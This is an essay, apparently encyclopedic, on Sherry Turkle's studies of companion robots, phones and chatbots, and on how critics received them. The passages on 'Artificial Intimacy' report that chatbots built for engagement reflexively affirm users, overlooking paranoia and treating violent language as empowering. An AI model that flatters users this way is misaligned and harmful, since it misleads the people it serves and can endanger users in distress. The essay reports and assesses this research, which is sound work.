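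Turkle's work with older people had 40 participants, according to NSF's *The Implications of Making Care-giving Robots Lifelike*. They tried Furbies, Sony's robot dog AIBO, and My Real Baby, a robot doll that cried until someone soothed it. Some explored the robot as a gadget. Others treated it as alive but were uncomfortable about their own involvement, and a third group treated it as conscious and became deeply attached. NSF does not say how many people were in each group.

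*Alone Together* (Turkle, 2011) gives the fullest account. Jonathan, a former computer technician, took apart My Real Baby, a robot doll, with a screwdriver until he reached a chip he could not interpret. Within months he had stopped mentioning programs and was telling the robot about his loneliness. He kept it in a closet so that they could talk in private. His neighbour Andy named his own doll after his ex-wife and used it to have the conversations with her that the divorce had prevented. Turkle left four of the dolls at one home over a summer and found seven in the autumn, because the staff had bought more on eBay.

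Most residents who could choose between a robot and one of Turkle's research assistants chose the assistant, which suggests that the robots were popular partly because the residents had so little company. At one home, Turkle suspected that some women put up with the Paro because an attractive young man came with it. She thought Andy would rather have talked to a person, but that Jonathan, who feared ridicule, preferred the machine.

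Turkle's most troubling case is Edna, 82, who lived at home and was playing with her two-year-old great-granddaughter when the researchers arrived with a My Real Baby. Edna spent most of the next hour on the doll. When the child brought her a cookie, Edna told her to be quiet because the baby was sleeping. When the researchers asked, Edna said she felt no connection to the doll and could not see why an older person would want one. Turkle's students were less alarmed, and one pointed out that nobody would have minded much if Edna had been absorbed in a beautiful cat.

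These cases are vivid, but outsiders cannot easily check them and have to trust Turkle's notes. In her 2007 account, Andy is 74, his ex-wife is Rose, and he says the doll has "something in the eyes" that resembles her. In the 2011 account, he is 76, his ex-wife is Edith, and the resemblance is "something in the face". Turkle disguises the people she studies, which explains the different names, and Andy may have made both remarks.

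### *Alone Together*

In the first half of *Alone Together* (Basic Books, January 2011), Turkle used these studies to argue that people had reached a "robotic moment". She wrote that they would "seriously consider robots not only as pets but as potential friends" (quoted in American Scientist, 2011). She stressed to Jenkins that this was a claim about people. No robot could love anyone, but many of her interviewees said they were ready for one to love them. One graduate student said she would trade in her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it behaved caringly.

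Robot builders answered Turkle's doubts. Rodney Brooks, who directed the MIT laboratory, argued that a robot's sadness could be a number in its code, and that human sadness is also a kind of number, the level of certain chemicals in the brain. Turkle replied that human feelings depend on having a body and having once been a dependent child. Breazeal proposed that robots have robot emotions, as dogs have dog emotions. Turkle objected that putting robot emotions in their own category does not make them genuine.

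The practical argument for robots was that too few people were available to look after the old, so a robot was better than nothing. Turkle thought the shortage came from a decision about money and was not inevitable. She preferred the response of some fifth graders, who asked, "Don't we have people for these jobs?" She suggested paying care workers better, and she accepted machines that fetch medicine or detect a fall. One student, whose mother had recently died, wished she could have worn powered arms to lift her mother herself, an idea Turkle admired.

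Turkle feared that companion robots would ease relatives' consciences. Tim, whose mother had a Paro, said the robot made it "easier to walk out that door". Turkle asks whether children like him will come to feel less need to visit, but she doesn't report that he or anyone else visited less. Her argument depends more on what she thinks people owe each other. A severely disabled former colleague, Richard, told her that nurses had pulled his hair and dragged him by his tubes, which a robot would never do. He still preferred the cruel nurse, because "she had a story" and he could find out about it. Other people Turkle met would rather have a robot bathe them, for privacy, and interviews cannot show which of them is right.

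The second half of the book is about phones and social networks. Turkle begins with seven young researchers she met at MIT's Media Lab in 1996, who carried computers in their backpacks, wore displays on their glasses and called themselves cyborgs. One said of his equipment, "I am naked without it." Within about ten years, smartphones had given nearly everyone a similar experience. According to Scientific American's *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, she interviewed hundreds of people about phones, social media and robots.

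Turkle expected to hear that teenagers were driving their parents crazy, but she often heard children complain about parents who read e-mail at dinner or never looked up at the playground. Teenagers told her they liked texting because they could hide and could edit what they said. A law professor who spent at least twelve hours a day online found that evenings with his family had become "flat time". Turkle connects the two halves of the book by arguing that robots and phones both give people control over their relationships. A robot gives people the feeling of company without another person's demands, and a phone lets them keep other people at a convenient distance.

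### Why she changed her mind

Turkle called *Alone Together* "a book of repentance". In Nolan and Turkle (2012), *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle*, she said the phrase was a little strong, since both of her earlier books on computers contained warnings. She meant that she had failed to foresee two changes, the first of them in AI. The researchers she knew in the 1980s had tried to make machines clever, but the new robot builders were making machines that looked people in the eye and said their names. She had not expected people to accept them so willingly. She was already uneasy in November 2006, when MIT News reported her telling an audience that parts of her research "gave me the chills".

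The second change was in life online. The MUD players had gone to a separate place and could bring back what they learned there. Turkle thought that people with a phone always in hand no longer went to a separate place, but were always performing and only partly present to whoever was in the room.

Turkle's reversal is smaller than it looks, because she still judged technology by whether it helped people reflect. In 1995 she valued virtual worlds when people used them to reflect on themselves, and in 2012 she complained that a thousand e-mails a day left no time for reflection. She did not object to digital messages as such, and said that a text of encouragement from her daughter just before a lecture "was like a kiss."

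### Critics and replies

Brabazon (2011), reviewing *Alone Together* for Times Higher Education, thought both the hopeful book and the worried one were exceptional, but held that communication platforms improve relationships when people use them appropriately. The blog post *Review of Sherry Turkle's Alone Together* (2011) was much harsher, complaining of "page after page of anecdotes" and comparing psychoanalysts to conspiracy theorists. Its writer admitted to skimming everything between the introduction and the conclusion, which is a poor basis for judging fieldwork. But the objection to anecdotes has some force. Although long interviews can show how a person experiences a phone, Turkle has no comparable interviews with similar people who lacked phones, so she can't show that phones have made people in general lonelier.

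Many readers took the book as an attack on technology. Jenkins, whose own work is more optimistic, started it looking for disagreements and found some, but judged it "anything but simplistic and one-sided". Turkle had told him years before that the public wanted simple answers from them both. She answered the charge of pessimism by saying that people are vulnerable to some of what technology offers but can learn to refuse it. She also rejected the word "addiction", because the cure for an addiction is to give up the substance, and nobody was going to give up the internet. She recommended modest steps, such as keeping phones away from the dinner table and walking down the hall to talk to a colleague.

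### *Reclaiming Conversation*

Turkle made those recommendations the centre of *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), for which she interviewed people in schools, universities, families and workplaces. One starting point was a middle school in upstate New York, where teachers asked her for advice because their pupils seemed slow to form friendships and to understand how other children felt.

Turkle argues that people who can be alone with their thoughts know who they are, so they can listen to someone else without needing constant reassurance. Conversation then teaches them to imagine another person's point of view and gives them more to think about when they are alone again. Phones, she argues, interfere with both solitude and conversation, because they fill every empty moment and let people escape whenever a conversation becomes dull or difficult.

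Turkle relied on psychologists' experiments as well as her interviews for evidence that phones affect conversation. She left her iPhone outside the studio for a radio interview that Michigan Public (2015) carried, explaining that the mere sight of a phone changes a conversation. In the best-known experiment, by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein, pairs of strangers talked with either a phone or a notebook nearby. Those near the phone felt less close to each other, especially when the topic was meaningful. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2018, they found no such effect.

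She also cited a study in which preteens who spent five days at an outdoor camp without screens improved more at reading emotions from faces than schoolmates who stayed behind. The campers also spent that time in close company, so the study can't separate the effect of having no screens from that of being together more. This probably doesn't matter much to Turkle's argument, since she credits the improvement to talking. She also found the result hopeful because it suggested that children recover quickly.

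Her broadest evidence, which she had already used in *Alone Together*, was an analysis of surveys of about fourteen thousand American college students over thirty years. Students' reported empathy fell sharply after 2000, and the researchers suggested online games and social networks as a possible cause. Sara Konrath, who led that analysis, and her colleagues later extended it to 2018 and found that empathy had been rising again since about 2008, just as smartphones spread. Turkle could not have known this in 2015, but it is a serious problem for the claim that phones were reducing empathy across a generation.

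Reviewers disagreed about how careful Turkle was with evidence. The novelist Jonathan Franzen, in the New York Times, called her "an empiricist among the cherry-picking anecdotalists". Four years earlier, the blogger had complained of almost the opposite. Turkle told critics that she was arguing for conversation and had nothing against technology.

### *The Empathy Diaries*

Turkle's next book was a memoir, *The Empathy Diaries*, which Penguin Press published in March 2021. Its account of her career covers Harvard, her fieldwork among the French analysts, her arrival at MIT and the writing of *The Second Self*. The main narrative ends in the mid-1980s, around the time she won tenure, so it leaves out the MUD players, the robot studies and the interviews about phones. She describes MIT colleagues who were brilliant with machines but inattentive to the people around them, and presents this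 as an early form of the loss of empathy she later found elsewhere.

The book was a critical success. Dwight Garner of the New York Times called it "a beautiful book" and said it felt like an instant classic of the genre. Reviewers who had wanted more evidence from Turkle had less to object to in a memoir, because its subject is one person's experience.

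## Work on chatbots, honors and present role, 2022 to 2026

Turkle first tried a companion chatbot during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a New York Times reporter told her that lonely people were turning to a program called Replika. She was afraid of not being able to say goodbye to people she loved, and told Replika how she felt. In 2024 she told The Tech that it could not know what that fear was like and was "so clearly the wrong interlocutor".

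OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people could confide in a fluent program. Turkle calls relationships with such programs "artificial intimacy" because they perform empathy without feeling it. In 2011 she had written that people were ready to accept machines as companions regardless of what the machines could do, and the new chatbots could do far more than a Furby or a robot seal.

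### The argument against pretend empathy

In autumn 2023 Turkle discussed chatbot therapists with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He said that a chatbot would have access to every paper on anxiety, and that the knowledge of billions of people would always beat the knowledge of one. Turkle writes that she found this view "stunning" in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, her preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of *Reclaiming Conversation*. She thinks patients change because of a relationship with a therapist, not because of information alone. She made this point in a talk at Harvard Law School on 20 March 2024, which the Harvard Gazette reported in *Lifting a few with my chatbot*. She also called the turn to chatbot companions "the greatest assault on empathy" she had ever seen.

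A week later MIT published her paper "Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?" in a collection on generative AI. GiveCare's *Turkle — Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?* summarises the argument. It starts from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machine intelligence by whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. Turkle thinks developers now apply a similar test to empathy, in which a program passes if it can judge someone's mood and say the right thing.

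Turkle defines empathy more strictly, as the capacity to put yourself in someone else's place, together with a commitment to stay with that person. She argues that a chatbot has no body, never grew up and does not fear illness or death, so it has no experience from which to imagine anyone else's. It also cannot commit to the user, because it does not care whether the user leaves to make dinner or to attempt suicide. She concludes that chatbots offer only "pretend empathy", and that people who accept it will come to expect less of the real kind.

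Turkle said at Harvard that many of the people she interviewed knew the chatbot's empathy was a pretence and found it fairly satisfying anyway. They told her that people disappoint and judge you, whereas a chatbot is "a sure thing". The claim that they will then expect less empathy from other people is harder to establish, because it does not follow from any definition. Someone can enjoy a performance while knowing it is one, as readers of novels do, without thinking less of their friends.

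Turkle's evidence for this claim comes mainly from interviews. According to a 2024 NPR report, she had interviewed hundreds of people about chatbots. One man in a stable marriage had a chatbot "girlfriend". He respected his wife, but she was busy with their children and he felt the romance had gone. The chatbot affirmed him and acted sexually interested, and he felt able to tell it his most intimate thoughts. Turkle said that such programs offer "the illusion of intimacy without the demands", and that people learn empathy by being vulnerable to each other. But the man was already unhappy with his marriage when he turned to the chatbot, so his case cannot show whether the chatbot drew him further from his wife.

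Her team also advertised for volunteers. In a notice on the social network Bluesky, Turkle asked for people who talked to AI, especially legal, medical and IT workers and parents who used it with their children. People who answer such a notice already use chatbots and want to discuss it, so their responses cannot be used to estimate how common relationships with chatbots are.

In June 2024 Turkle tried out her argument on her Radcliffe classmates at a reunion. OpenAI had recently released a version of ChatGPT that spoke, with pauses and catches in its voice that suggested concern. She held up her phone and told ChatGPT that the reunion was emotionally difficult and that she had not slept. It answered so sympathetically that she was surprised, although she had been practising with it for days. She spent the rest of the talk explaining that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. Over the following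 days, her classmates asked her to help them install ChatGPT.

### *Artificial Intimacy*

Little, Brown published *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines* (Turkle, 2026) on 29 September 2026. The book follows the life cycle from childhood through adolescence, love and work to death. Turkle concludes that "we're doing ourselves a tremendous disservice at every moment in the life cycle" (quoted in Dizikes, 2026).

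One of the children, an eight-year-old boy in Chicago, uses the same phone to call his grandparents in China and to talk to ChatGPT. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay that quotes the book at length, reports that he regards his grandparents and ChatGPT as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. Turkle found "no bubbling up of big questions" when children talked to her about chatbots, whereas the children on the beach in the 1980s had been full of such questions. If she is right, a far more capable machine now makes children less curious about minds. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the earlier children were meeting their first talking or game-playing machines and today's children have grown up with them.

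Turkle makes a related complaint about the Ropet, a furry digital pet. A child has to win a frightened puppy's trust slowly, but can get instant affection from a Ropet by saying something nice to it. She thinks the Ropet, like the Furby, takes over the child's part in inventing the story, and she now adds that children learn to ask only the questions the machine can answer.

Turkle experimented on herself to study chatbots and the end of life. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how Turkle's research associate fed *The Empathy Diaries* into ChatGPT and told it to play Turkle's late mother. Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, and the program described a quiet, warm morning by the sea. She found the reply sentimental and full of clichés. She knew nobody was there, yet she kept asking increasingly personal questions.

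The book's central claim is that people who get used to pretend empathy begin to find other people "too much work". Turkle thinks this happens because chatbots follow what she calls a golden rule of neutralising bad feelings, soothing anxiety and affirming the user. Friends sometimes disagree or scold, and they expect us to hear about their own troubles. Someone used to constant affirmation may therefore think friends lack empathy and turn away from them. Turkle considers this friction valuable because people come to understand one another by working through it.

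She reports that teachers describe pupils who don't seem able to put themselves in other children's places. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because teachers in upstate New York told her nearly the same thing before *Reclaiming Conversation* appeared in 2015, and at that time she blamed phones. She also writes that talking to a chatbot sends our mirror neurons "into a kind of overdrive" as they search for an inner state that does not exist. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Neuroscientists disagree about how much they contribute to human empathy, but Turkle's argument doesn't depend on them.

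Turkle also makes a more specific charge about users in distress. She writes that "in case after case" the chatbots that developers had optimised for empathy and engagement did the most harm, because they overlooked paranoia and treated violent language as empowering. This harm can occur without any slow change in what people expect from their friends, and it is easier to check because the conversations leave a written record.

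### Brian

Brian, whose name Turkle changed, is a middle-aged financial consultant who spends his day in front of three screens. He uses two for his job and the third for a chatbot he has given a woman's name. He spent years travelling for work and never married. Dizikes writes that he and a woman he had been seeing had recently broken up. She had told him he was emotionally unavailable, and he asked the chatbot whether she had a point.

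Turkle calls this "an extraordinary moment", because he was asking an object without emotions whether he withheld his own. She paraphrases his request as "Speak to me about what you cannot experience." In a passage that Cooperman quotes, apparently about the same man, Turkle writes that he trusts the program because it doesn't care. A former girlfriend may be angry and a friend may be loyal, but a chatbot seems not to take sides. Turkle thinks people like Brian are redefining truth as something that can come only from "a voice from nowhere". She objects that this voice also has biases, which come from its training material.

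The chatbot might still have helped Brian despite having no feelings, just as a reader can recognise himself in a psychology textbook's description of emotional withdrawal. The more serious problem is that its only information about the relationship was what Brian typed. If Turkle is right about the golden rule, its design also favoured comforting answers. The woman could have told him when he had shut her out, and asking her would have required him to do what she said he avoided.

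However, Brian found closeness hard before he started using his chatbot. His case is good evidence that a person who finds closeness hard can use a chatbot to avoid it, but it does not show that chatbots make people emotionally unavailable.

### Programs that say "I"

Turkle objects above all to chatbots that speak in the first person. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she told Laine Perfas (2026) that "there is no 'I' there" and called the practice "the original sin of chatbots". She argues that people respond instinctively to anything that addresses them as a self. But a program that predicts likely next words can say "I" when no one is there to care about the user.

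Cooperman gives AI developers' usual reply that people will treat machines as human whatever the machines are called or call themselves, just as they name their cars. Turkle answers that naming a car is projection, in which the owner does all the imagining. A chatbot, however, is a relational artifact, and she writes that such objects "demand to be treated as sentient and caring".

Her distinction is sound, but her own research suggests that removing the pronoun "I" would have little effect. Ruth decided that the Paro robot seal was sad even though it did not speak. ChatGPT's voice impressed Turkle at the reunion partly because of its pauses and tone, which would remain if developers removed "I". The change would still be easy to make, and it would stop programs from making a claim about themselves that Turkle considers false.

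It is also unclear who is being deceived, since many users know that the program feels nothing. In her session with the imitation of her mother, Turkle had no false beliefs about it but was drawn in anyway, which suggests that the deceit she has in mind works on people's feelings even when they know the facts. Her position is compatible with her early interest in Lacan, who thought that even a human "I" gives a misleading impression of a single self in charge. She objects that a chatbot lacks a body, a history and a stake in the conversation, all of which a person has, however divided the self may be.

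### What she wants done

Turkle told The Tech that she tries "to put technology in its place", and that video calls with people far away are a gift. But she thinks chatbots should "stay in their lane" and not be used for friendship, love or therapy. *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) reports that she had already argued for this limit in a keynote at a conference on AI and democracy.

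Turkle advises users to keep reminding themselves that they are talking to a program. She again recommends phone-free places, including the kitchen, the car and the classroom, and wants people to act as "empowered consumers" who can refuse a product. She also wants public money for therapy, social work, libraries, parks and teen centers, where people can meet. According to the subheading of her Atlantic essay, "The Original Sin of AI", the harms "are clear enough to do something about them now".

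Companies often defend chatbot therapists by saying there are too few human ones. Turkle told Laine Perfas that there will certainly be too few if governments withdraw funding and society spends its resources on data centers. In her view, the technology industry worsens a problem and then sells the solution, as when social media companies that left people isolated offer them chatbot friends.

She gave the same answer about robots in nursing homes, and it has the same limitation. She may be right about budgets, but a person on a waiting list needs help before the budgets change. WFDD cites a study in which 3 percent of participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The share is small and self-reported, but those people may not have had access to a therapist. Turkle would have to argue that the harm to everyone else outweighs this benefit, and interviews with users cannot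 measure that.

### Reception

Reviewers were mostly admiring. Becky Hogge, in the Financial Times of 6 October 2026, wrote that Turkle "argues strongly" that chatbots are "inadequate companions for life's journey", according to the extract in MIT News' *Artificial Intimacy*. Hogge also noted that Turkle grounded her analysis in academic literature and illustrated it with "often haunting vignettes". In the New York Times, Jennifer Szalai picked out the closing warning that AI has encouraged a descent into "passivity and post-truth", and thought it rang "terribly true". In the New Republic of 20 November, So placed Turkle beside the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman. He wrote that much of the debate about social media and AI still takes place on territory "she first mapped".

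The page for Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* on her website quotes many more reviews, all favourable, as expected of an author's own selection, but one of them points to a difficulty. Andrew McDiarmid, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, observes that Turkle admits that sometimes all the real has going for it "is that it actually is real". If a human friend is worth more simply for being real, then no number of contented chatbot users could prove her wrong, and she need not show that chatbots harm them. Richard, the disabled colleague who preferred a cruel nurse to a gentle robot, would have agreed with her. But Turkle also makes the factual claim that chatbots damage people's capacity for empathy, and readers who do not share Richard's preference will want stronger evidence for it.

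According to Turkle's website, over 70 percent of teenagers "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". This appears to misstate the result of a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Far fewer used one for emotional support.

The Financial Times named the book one of its five best technology books of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times and the Guardian also included it in their year-end lists. The Los Angeles Times called it "an alarming book, but not alarmist".

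### Honors

Fellowships from the Guggenheim and Rockefeller foundations paid for the later years of Turkle's work on *The Second Self*, so both awards date from about the early 1980s. The book made her known outside universities. Ms. magazine named her a woman of the year, and Esquire listed her among people under forty who were changing the nation, which must have been before she turned forty in 1988.

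In 2013 Harvard's graduate school awarded Turkle its Centennial Medal, which recognises alumni for their contributions to society. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society whose members choose new ones, elected her in 2014. In 2016 *Reclaiming Conversation* won the Zócalo Book Prize, which the Los Angeles organisation Zócalo Public Square gives to a nonfiction book about community and human connection. Turkle has also received awards named after Walter Ong, who studied how writing changed human thought, and Everett Rogers, who studied how new technologies spread.

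### Position in December 2026

Turkle remains in MIT's STS program, where she holds the Abby Rockefeller Mauzé chair in the social studies of science and technology. On her profile page there, she describes herself as a licensed clinical psychologist and lists generative AI among her fields.

It is less clear whether the Initiative on Technology and Self is still active. MIT used to call Turkle its "founder and current director" and now calls her its "founding director", a title she could keep even if it had closed. Her notice for volunteers described the team only as "MIT researchers". She is evidently still directing research, but perhaps no longer through the Initiative.

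In spring 2024 Turkle taught two courses, one on things and thinking and one on science and memoir. In the memoir course, students interviewed a classmate and wrote about part of that person's life before writing about their own. She told The Tech that she was trying to change how her students thought about technology, and that the course led them to reflect on their connection to their work. It is uncertain whether she was still teaching in late 2026.

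Turkle has become one of the people American journalists call when they write about AI companions. In May 2026 she commented for CNN on AI and loneliness (Daniel, 2026, *No, AI isn’t going to fix the loneliness epidemic*). When her book came out that autumn, she gave interviews to Slate, the Harvard Gazette and Wired. She told Steven Levy, who interviewed her for Wired, that she had seen chatbots become "dangerously enmeshed" with people (MIT News, *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*).
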